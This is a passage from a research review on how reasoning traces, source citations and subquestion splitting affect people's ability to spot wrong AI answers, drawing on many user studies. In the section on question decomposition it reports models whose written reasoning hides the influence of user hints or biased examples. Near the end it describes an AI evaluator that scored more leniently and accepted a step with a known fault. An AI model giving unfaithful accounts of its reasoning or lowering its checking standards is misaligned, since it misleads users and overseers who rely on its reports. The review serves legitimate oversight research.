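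*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment with problems that people could attempt themselves, found that reasoning traces did harm. Its 559 participants answered ten logic questions in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot that was right on five of them. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and a third saw the full trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

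| Display | Questions answered correctly (of 10) | Participants' estimate of their own score | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Someone who copied every answer from the chatbot would have scored 5, so the group with full traces did only slightly better than copying. About 35% of that group described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. About a fifth of the trace group instead said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning.

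The experiment doesn't show that the length of the trace caused the lower score. The other two groups used GPT-5, which provides only summaries, so the full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models had the same score, but the models' explanations may not have been equally clear. The trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust but made no significant difference to the score. The researchers report total scores rather than how often people accepted right and wrong answers, so the results don't show whether people with traces followed more wrong advice or made more mistakes of their own.

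Arguments can also weaken people's judgement about everyday matters. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They tested the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. One question was where a person without a car could listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" on the grounds that bedrooms are private and quiet, and against it on the grounds that many people share one.

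| Arguments shown | Social questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Gap | General questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Reading an argument for an answer led people to rate wrong answers as more plausible and right answers as slightly less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that right answers lost plausibility because arguing for something obvious implies that it is in doubt. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers shrank with every kind of argument, including when people read both sides. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study that used the same scale, so differences between the two groups of raters could explain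 some of the change.

This result counts against two-sided explanations as a general remedy, but it doesn't contradict the experiment with exam problems. Most adults already know whether a bedroom is private, so a clever argument can only distract them. The high school graduates could barely tell right answers from wrong ones without help, so almost any relevant information could improve their judgement. Explanations probably help when they provide information readers lack and hurt when they distract readers from what they already know, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

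### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

Park and colleagues, whose readers often missed skipped steps in moral reasoning, also varied how certain the text sounded. They wrote hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral and confident ("definitely", "without doubt") versions of each chain of thought, with the same argument. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed.

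These averages appear to include chains without errors, so they combine correct detections with false alarms. Confident wording might therefore have made people less suspicious of both sound and flawed reasoning. If so, it could have had little effect on how well they told the two apart. Park and colleagues report that the effect of confident wording was largest for omissions. They also found that when six models explained such judgements, roughly 35 to 50% of the texts contained expressions of certainty and 24 to 48% contained hedges.

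*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each of the 68 participants saw six answers with reasoning, which was sound in three cases and flawed in three. The reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, a statement of doubt or neither.

| Feature of the reasoning | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|
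| Sound | 94% |
| Flawed | 86% |
| Ends with a statement of confidence | 96% |
| Ends with neither | 91% |
| Ends with a statement of doubt | 84% |

The 86% figure may not show severe overreliance, because in the example that Sun and colleagues print, the answer is right even when the reasoning is wrong. The flawed version puts Miami in California, then mentions the Atlantic and correctly concludes that the city isn't on the West Coast. People who accepted that answer were right to do so. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the experiment shows that people notice bad reasoning and sometimes reject a right answer because of it, but not whether reasoning helps them catch wrong answers. The experiment also had no group that saw answers without reasoning. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or at the press of a button made no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people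 in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Statements of confidence changed participants' trust in Sun and colleagues' study, but confident wording did not in Park and colleagues' study. This may be because each of Sun's participants saw all three endings, which made the contrast obvious, while each of Park's read only one text. In both studies, the wording affected people's responses even though the argument was the same. If a model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, readers can't use its tone to judge whether an answer is correct.

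### Why readers might accept a wrong answer

One explanation is that people tend to take fluency, the ease of reading a text, as a sign that the text is true or that they have understood it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, warranted or not.

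Fernandes and colleagues looked for evidence of fluency, meaning how easily people process a text. People who saw a trace or a summary found the chatbot more interesting and enjoyable, and those who enjoyed it more overestimated their own scores by more. Trust in the chatbot did not predict overestimation after controlling for enjoyment. These results are consistent with fluency, but enjoyment is only an indirect sign of it, and the researchers measured enjoyment after the task instead of varying it. Overestimating one's own score also isn't the same as accepting a wrong answer.

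Palod and colleagues propose a related explanation, that traces use the familiar language of someone solving a problem. R1 writes phrases such as "But wait" and "Let's check", and readers may infer that a model which double-checks its work is probably right. This is speculation, and the ratings don't support it very well. Participants found the trace helpful in only 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided explanation, which has none of this hesitation. An experiment could test the idea by removing such phrases and leaving the mathematics unchanged.

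Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first impression, may make readers less critical of the reasoning behind a plausible answer. In the moral judgement study, people who missed the error in a flawed chain agreed with the verdict more than people who reported one (4.08 against 3.30 on a seven-point scale), and almost as much as people who read a chain without errors (4.21). But the causation could run either way, since noticing an error is a good reason to disagree. Hiding the answer until people have read the reasoning might reduce anchoring. In the logic experiment, the group that had to press a button to see the answer had the lowest scores, but it also used a different model, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from hiding the answer.

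The last explanation is that checking takes too much effort. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argues that continuous text makes readers keep track of facts, inferences and intermediate results at once, and that this gets harder when an early error spreads through later steps. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people verify an answer only when doing so is easy enough. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's traces the hardest to understand, the most mentally demanding and the most frustrating of the texts they saw. They found summaries of the same traces easier.

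The evidence on effort is somewhat mixed. In the logic experiment, about 10% of the people shown full traces complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them. But the three groups rated their workload similarly, between 44 and 46 out of 100. This could be because people skimmed the long traces, which would make them less tiring. Fernandes and colleagues think roughly this happened, and that participants treated a coherent-looking trace as a substitute for checking. If so, making a display easier to read may not lead to more checking unless it also makes errors easier to see.

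### What AI products show their users

Most users of leading products don't see the model's full reasoning. Palod and colleagues reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed what appeared to be summaries. According to Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT's reasoning typically sits in a drop-down panel that users have to open to read. Some developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, show full traces.

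It can be hard to tell whether a user is reading a model's actual reasoning or commentary on it. Fernandes and colleagues treat the readable text from gpt-oss-20b as its complete reasoning, while Palod and colleagues describe the text from the same family of models as commentary, separate from the actual reasoning and possibly written afterwards.

For someone choosing among current products, the results for summaries are therefore more relevant than those for full traces. Neither the logic experiment nor the exam experiment found that summaries clearly improved accuracy, and neither included a panel that people could leave closed. A small model told to be very concise wrote the summaries of the exam solutions, so a company's own summaries might keep more of the steps a reader needs to check.

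## Does cited evidence expose wrong answers better than an explanation?

A passage from a source gives readers something outside the AI system to compare the answer with, which an AI-written explanation does not. In a 2026 experiment, people with source passages rejected about 81% of wrong answers, while people with an AI explanation rejected about 41%. The advantage shrinks when the passages leave out something important, or when people see only links, which they rarely open.

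One item in that experiment, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), concerned an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland. The wrong answer was that feeding the bird's predators had led to a 35% rise in breeding success. According to the article, nest predation fell from 53% to 22% and chicks per hen rose by 130%. An evaluator who has the relevant paragraph can compare the figures and reject the answer, but one who has only an explanation can't check its claim that the answer fits the article.

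### Source passages or an AI explanation?

Irons and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, had 162 people each check 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers got these by asking a model for plausible but incorrect answers. One group could open the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third an AI explanation.

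| Available to the evaluator | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 74% | 0.65 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 81% | 0.65 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 41% | 0.39 |

The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Both rates count the right answers that people accepted. Acceptance adds the wrong answers they accepted, and accuracy adds the wrong answers they rejected. If exactly 30% of answers are wrong, and w is the share of those that people accept, subtracting one rate from the other gives

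w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, largely because most answers were right. If half the answers had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given accuracies of 82%, 82% and 69%. When Irons and colleagues analysed the wrong answers separately, the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups.

People with explanations were as confident in their verdicts as everyone else, but they put more trust in the AI that produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the passage group and 4.1 for the article group). Irons and colleagues relate this to older automation research, which found that systems that gather information tend to help people, but systems that also recommend a decision can make people less likely to notice errors.

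The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage, however. The researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but it was the same model that had written the answers. The result therefore shows the danger of presenting a one-sided justification as an independent check. An explanation from a model that actually checked the answer might have done better.

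Passages worked less well for some kinds of answer. When the answer was a single fact, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. When it was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, although that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not mention every item in a list, such as all the threats to an animal, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm. That would explain why the passage group accepted fewer right answers than the article group.

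The analysis also left out people who mostly hadn't opened the material, so the figures describe evaluators who look at the evidence they have. Many users of real products don't look at the evidence.

### What happens when people get both?

Many products show an explanation and sources together. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested that combination with an older version of ChatGPT. Eighty people in five groups each judged 20 claims about general knowledge, half of them true. The claims' writers had tried to fool whoever checked them. Depending on the group, participants saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation that ChatGPT wrote from them, or both. ChatGPT's own verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

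| Shown with the claim | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was right | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and explanations took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Passages avoided that harm without doing much good, since 54% on a true-or-false question is barely better than guessing. (A fifth group, with a two-sided explanation, scored 56% on the same claims.)

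Adding passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, a difference that could easily be chance with 16 people in each group. People who had both the explanation and the passages took slightly longer than people who had only the passages, so they probably read the passages. Even so, when ChatGPT was wrong, most of their verdicts matched its answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that used links instead of passages. In it, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly. Some of the system's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

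| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones, as expected from how the questions were chosen. Links alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With both links and an explanation, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as they did with no help. Even in the best condition, they accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

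Most of the benefit of links went to people who opened them. When people opened at least one link, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When they had links but didn't open any, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. A link usually leads to a whole page, and the reader still has to find the relevant line.

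Explanations sometimes exposed wrong answers by contradicting themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but Brazil has 213 million people and the continent has 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap, since only three questions had contradictory explanations and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions. Si and colleagues also found that when people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself.

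### What does the evidence need to contain?

A passage can support part of an answer without being enough to check it. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, one question asked which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*, and the model answered Alicia Vikander. The first passage showed that she was in the film, but readers needed the second to learn that she is Swedish, which made the answer wrong. Across all the questions, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had the second passage.

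Another group in that study sometimes received a second passage that was on the right topic but didn't help to answer the question.

| Second passage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 93% | 53% | 0.40 |
| On topic but unhelpful | 74% | 60% | 0.14 |

People who never received a second passage had a discrimination of 0.28, so an unhelpful passage may be worse than none. The harm came mostly from people rejecting right answers, perhaps because they expected the passage to confirm the answer and it didn't. Each group had only about 24 people, so the comparison is tentative. Relevant passages may also have made people more confident in their mistaken verdicts (3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.55), but the increase did not meet the study's corrected threshold for significance.

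In the same study, highlighting the important sentences made almost no difference. People accepted 46% of wrong answers with highlights and 47% without.

Highlighting made people faster but less critical in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which used colours to link the answer to facts in the question. The 63 participants, all students, each checked ten solutions, with at most two minutes per solution. They took 47 seconds on average with colour and 62 seconds without it. With colour, they also accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers, perhaps because some assumed that matching colours meant the reasoning was sound.

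The same technique also makes models more accurate, but by a rough estimate the gain is too small to make up for the weaker checking. Across 17 sets of test problems, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 averaged 85.4% with ordinary prompts and 87.2% with prompts that asked for highlights. If the acceptance rates from the human test are applied to these averages, then out of 100 answers, readers of plain text would accept about 4 of the 15 wrong ones, and readers of coloured text about 6 of the 13 wrong ones.

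Evidence does better when it contains the information needed to test the claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyses website visitors' behaviour. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between filling the cart and checking out. When the reader hovers over the number, a panel shows that the system looked only at mobile visitors from South Africa, that 67.3% of them put something in the cart, and that 36% reached the checkout. The reader can see that 31.3% is the difference between those two percentages, so it is a share of all those visitors. Among those who had filled a cart, about 47% abandoned their purchase.

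Law and colleagues compared such panels with program code and with no explanation in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, every claim was right, and people rated the claims more accurate with the panels than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones less accurate with the panels than with code or with no explanation. A good format should produce both effects, but they were found in separate experiments and concern ratings of accuracy, not decisions to accept or reject claims.

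Showing only that sources exist seems to help people very little in spotting wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or medication. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, which people could see but not open. The icons made no significant difference to how accurate people rated the answers. Overall, people rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.63.

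### How do citations fail?

The simplest failure is a citation that doesn't support the claim. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that the number of links per answer, which ranged from 1.3 to 4.0 depending on the model, did not predict how accurate the answers were or how well the sources supported them. Some citations also lead to websites that don't exist, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees found.

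A quotation can also make a bad argument more persuasive. Participants in the study by Si and colleagues said they found ChatGPT's explanations especially convincing when the explanations quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. For example, the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT attributed the third-place ranking to Wikipedia. Readers can catch this type of error only if they can see the original text.

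Cited evidence can mislead more subtly when a system looks for a passage to fit an answer it has already given. Irons and colleagues selected paragraphs in roughly this way, by searching the article for the words in the answer. Their wrong answers were invented, so no paragraph could really support them. But suppose an article describes a study in Scotland and mentions an earlier one in Canada. If the AI system wrongly names Canada as the location, a search for matching words could find the sentence about the earlier study. The evaluator would see a genuine quotation that appears to confirm the answer.

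The evaluator may also never see a passage that counts against the answer, such as the mention of the 14 adults in the bus problem. An argument tree that ends in quotations can omit such a passage too. For web searches, *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating a system's citations as a complete record of what it read. The paper cites research that distinguishes the pages a system appears to have visited from those it cites.

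Sometimes the search misses evidence that nobody has hidden. In the study by Si and colleagues, the ten retrieved paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of claims. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 80% of claims when the evidence was complete and 68% when it was incomplete. People's verdicts were also less accurate then.

Access to the full document solves this problem only if the evaluator finds the missing passage. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than people with three paragraphs (74% compared with 81%). They accepted more right answers, but took about 13 seconds longer per answer.

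### How often do people open cited links?

People say they check sources more often than records of their behaviour suggest. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page included an AI Overview, Google's summary above the search results, people clicked a source it cited in only about 1% of visits.

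Many searches are trivial, so this figure doesn't show how often people check answers that matter to them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. This task gave the students a reason to look at sources, but they rarely did. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%.

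Two surveys from 2026 asked people whether they click through from chatbots to sources. According to The Decoder, 4% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets, including people who don't use chatbots for news, said they always or often do. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports on a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

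| Study | Situation | How often people opened links |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Ordinary Google searches with an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging chatbots' answers | About 12% at most |
| Kim and colleagues | Paid participants answering hard questions | 26% of answers with links; 61% of people never opened one |
| Reuters Institute | Survey in 27 markets | 4% say always or often |
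| Reeves | Survey in the UK | One in four ChatGPT users say they click through |

These rates measure different things, but none of these studies found that most people opened the links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 63% of wrong answers after opening a link and 76% when they didn't. If opening the link caused the whole difference, and people opened one for 12% of answers, they would accept roughly 74% of wrong answers overall, only about 2 points fewer than if nobody opened any.

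Some people check in ways that can't reveal much. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that some participants checked a chatbot's information with the same chatbot.

A short quotation next to the claim would save people from clicking through to the source. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred this to a bare link because it took less effort and showed which part of the source the answer relied on. But there were only eight of them, and they commented on pictures of possible designs, so it is unclear how often they would compare the quotation with the claim in everyday use.

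## Why might subquestions be easier to check, and what can they hide?

A quotation can confirm that a bus seats 48, but not that the reasoning from 48 seats to a price is sound. Subquestions are meant to make a wrong step in the reasoning easier to find. But the list of subquestions may be incomplete, and a model can combine correct subanswers badly.

### The case for splitting

A good subquestion includes its inputs, as in "How many 48-seat buses do 154 people need?", so the evaluator can check its answer without reading the other steps and say which subanswer is wrong. In prose, the same step might read "so that gives 3", and the evaluator has to look back to find out what "that" refers to.

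*LogicTrack* (2026) builds these properties into an automatic checker. The model must write each step as a set of inputs, an explanation and a conclusion. A second model translates the step into formal logic so a program can test it, and the system logs the result. Later steps can use a conclusion only after it has passed.

Subquestion trees are based on factored cognition, which *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, describes as dividing complicated thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. In a 2018 talk, Ought proposed giving each subquestion to a different person for about 15 minutes. That person would see only the subquestion, any attached material, and the answers to further subquestions they chose to ask. Nobody could then rely on unstated knowledge from earlier in the task, so the written record would contain everything passed between workers.

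*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) turned the idea into a way of training AI. A person chooses subquestions, copies of the AI system answer them, and the person uses the subanswers to answer the original question. The system then learns to imitate the combined result.

Ought, which later tested the approach with human judges, also pointed out a type of problem that seems hard to split. Someone solving an exercise halfway through a math textbook relies on concepts they developed over many earlier exercises, and it isn't clear how a series of people with 15 minutes each could replace that experience.

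### Subquestions in one context or several

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. One of the test questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The paper compared three ways of answering.

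With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned in prose and then answered. In the second method, the model wrote and answered a subquestion about when The Shins formed (1996), then one about when Paramore formed (2004), and then answered yes. It did all this in one context, so it could see the original question and everything it had written so far.

In the third method, the model first listed its subquestions, then answered each one in a fresh context that contained neither the original question nor the other subquestions. It then updated the list, filling in answers where later subquestions needed them, and repeated the process until it had enough information. Finally, it received the original question again with all the subquestions and subanswers. The separate contexts were meant to keep out irrelevant influences. For example, if a user hints that the answer to the original question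 is no, the hint can't sway a model whose context contains only "When was the band The Shins formed?"

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They tested faithfulness in three ways:

- They cut the reasoning short after each step and asked for an answer. A model that gives the same answer without most of its reasoning probably wasn't relying on it.
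- They had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the later steps to follow from it, then checked whether the final answer changed.
- They added a misleading influence to the prompt, either a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or a set of worked examples whose answer was always A. The model never mentioned these influences in the reasoning that the researchers read, so a drop in accuracy meant that something unstated had affected its answers.

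| Measure | Prose | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when a user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every example has answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

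Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning by these measures, although the differences in the last row are small and the researchers attributed the gain to noise. The results for subquestions in a single context were mixed. Compared with prose, the model was much more sensitive to inserted mistakes but no more sensitive to shortened reasoning, and a user's suggestion misled it more often. Much of the benefit seems to come from hiding the original question rather than from the question-and-answer layout. If a product displayed a neat list of subquestions that the model wrote in a single context, its users would get little of that benefit.

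Answering subquestions in separate contexts is also less accurate than reasoning in prose. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning. Prose reasoning added about 6 points to that score, and separately answered subquestions added about 2. On elementary science questions, answering subquestions separately did worse than no reasoning (85.7% compared with 88.0%).

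The study measured a model's behaviour and had no human evaluators judge the answers, so it can't show whether people find errors more easily in subquestions. People would need to catch a larger share of errors with subquestions to make up for the model's lower accuracy. Out of 100 answers, about 14 were wrong with prose and 18 when subquestions were answered in separate contexts. If people accepted half of the wrong answers with prose, they would have to accept no more than about 38% with subquestions to avoid accepting more errors overall.

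### What newer studies have found

Later work has raised doubts about how to interpret such tests. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) put mistakes into the last third of solutions to school math problems. A small open-weight model's accuracy fell 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but only 4 points after Garcia removed that line. The test had mostly measured where the answer appeared, not which steps the model relied on. The effect was close to zero in the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters.

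Garcia didn't test subquestions, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model rewrite the later steps instead of leaving them in place, so the criticism doesn't apply directly. Still, the three formats may differ in how plainly they state an answer along the way. Rewriting also means the model could correct the inserted mistake in its later steps, and its answer would then stay the same even though it had used its reasoning.

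*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that reasoning labelled unfaithful mostly accompanies wrong answers, so a measure that seems to detect unfaithfulness may largely be detecting errors. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), the source of the shortening test, had already noted that reasoning written after the model has reached an answer can still be faithful. Splitting questions into subquestions is also no longer the only proposed remedy for unfaithful reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports promising results from training models to pass the relevant information through the written reasoning instead of straight from the prompt to the answer.

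The loss of accuracy has persisted in newer models. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models factual questions that take several steps, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They checked by hand how each question was split, so a missing subquestion couldn't explain the results. Averaged over six sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, gained about 11 points when it answered the subquestions in one context and 12 points in separate contexts. GPT-5.1 gained only 0.3 points in one context and lost 3.7 points in separate contexts. Its 4-point gap between the two methods is almost the same as in the 2023 experiment.

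An answer reached through subquestions can still be useful as a check on a direct answer. Madhwal and colleagues found that when a strong model's two answers disagreed, the direct one was very often wrong. An evaluator could use such a disagreement as a warning without reading any of the reasoning.

Separate contexts also have an advantage that the 2023 experiment didn't measure. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that when unrelated material surrounds a problem, models reason less about it, in one case by 74%, and double-check themselves less often. Putting two olympiad-level problems in one message lowered the accuracy of five models by 10 to 20 points. Those two problems were unrelated, however, whereas subquestions in a tree are usually related, so hiding the rest of the tree can remove something the model needs.

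### The subquestion nobody asked

The main objection to checking a tree one piece at a time is that a subquestion may be missing. In the bus tree that leaves out the 14 adults, every subanswer is correct, so an evaluator who checks each one perfectly will still accept £630.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, 10 contain a wrong subanswer and 10 are missing a subquestion. An evaluator who checks every subanswer perfectly, but never checks whether any subquestions are missing, accepts all 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Discrimination is 0.5, and more careful checking of subanswers can't raise it.

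*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check the split itself. It borrows three tests from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, and adds a fourth for redundancy. The bus examples here show what each test would catch.

| Test | What the evaluator asks | A bus tree that fails |
|---|---|---|
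| Relevance | Does this subanswer make a difference to the conclusion? | It asks what colour the buses are |
| Acceptability | Is this subanswer true? | It says that 154 people need 3 buses |
| Redundancy | Does this subanswer add anything to the others? | It asks for the number of seats twice, in different words |
| Sufficiency | If every subanswer is true, does the conclusion follow? | It never asks about the 14 adults |

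Acceptability is the only one of these tests that an evaluator can apply to a subanswer by itself. To test sufficiency, they need the original problem and the whole list, so they can check whether the conclusion could be wrong even if every subanswer is right. That is possible here because 3 buses can hold the 140 pupils but not all 154 people.

Weir and colleagues applied the tests to about 1,000 splits that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had proposed for science and general-knowledge questions. Each split consisted of two or three statements meant to support an answer. One split was meant to support the claim that the actor Frank Vincent had appeared in several mob films by the director Ralph De Vito. Its statements were that Vincent appeared in several mob films and that De Vito directed several mob films. Both were relevant, but they did not establish that these were the same films.

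Only 27% of the splits passed, which took a score of at least 4 out of 5 for sufficiency. In 49% of them, at least one statement was irrelevant, and in 36% at least one was redundant. Some of the splits argued for wrong answers on purpose, and a search program had generated many candidates to be filtered later. These figures therefore aren't failure rates for explanations of right answers. The models are also old. When the researchers trained smaller models on GPT-4's judgements under these tests and used them to filter out bad splits, the program's accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 72.8% to 79.2%.

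The tests take effort to apply. Pairs of annotators, who had all co-written the paper, followed a list of more than 30 detailed conditions, but their initial verdicts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, compared with almost 1 for errors in simple puzzles.

In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) had models turn questions about a database of American bridges into database queries, and people judged 96.9% of 258 subquestions valid. This figure isn't directly comparable to Weir and colleagues' less favorable result, because it describes subquestions one at a time, while Weir and colleagues judged whether a whole set was enough. A set of valid subquestions can still leave out one that is needed.

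Asking more subquestions doesn't always make checking more accurate. In *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), an AI checker scored generated material by answering subquestions about it. Its average error was 0.083 with at most 10 subquestions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. The longer lists could include repeated questions and requirements that weren't in the original instructions.

An evaluator may notice an omission and still accept the answer. *Dual-Track CoT* (2026) describes a case much like the missing adults, in which a model left 23 post-it notes out of a calculation. The AI evaluator pointed this out and asked for a correction. After several failed attempts, the evaluator scored more leniently and accepted a step with the same fault.

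### Lost context and faulty joins

A subquestion can omit information that was obvious in the original problem. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that produced the subproblem "Reverse the following list:" without including the list. An evaluator would spot that immediately, but a missing condition is harder to notice when the subquestion still makes sense. If the original problem asks for the cheapest bus with wheelchair access, and the subquestion asks only for the cheapest bus, the subanswer may be correct but useless for solving the original problem.

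The same risk exists in current AI agents that delegate work. In *Hermes* (2026), the models that carry out the smallest tasks never get the original problem, and the model that delegated the work gets only their reports. *PARSER* (2026) describes occasional failures in a similar design, where each assistant model gets a query and a piece of a long document but not the reasoning behind the query. In other cases, the main model avoided the problem by sending more specific queries and comparing the answers.

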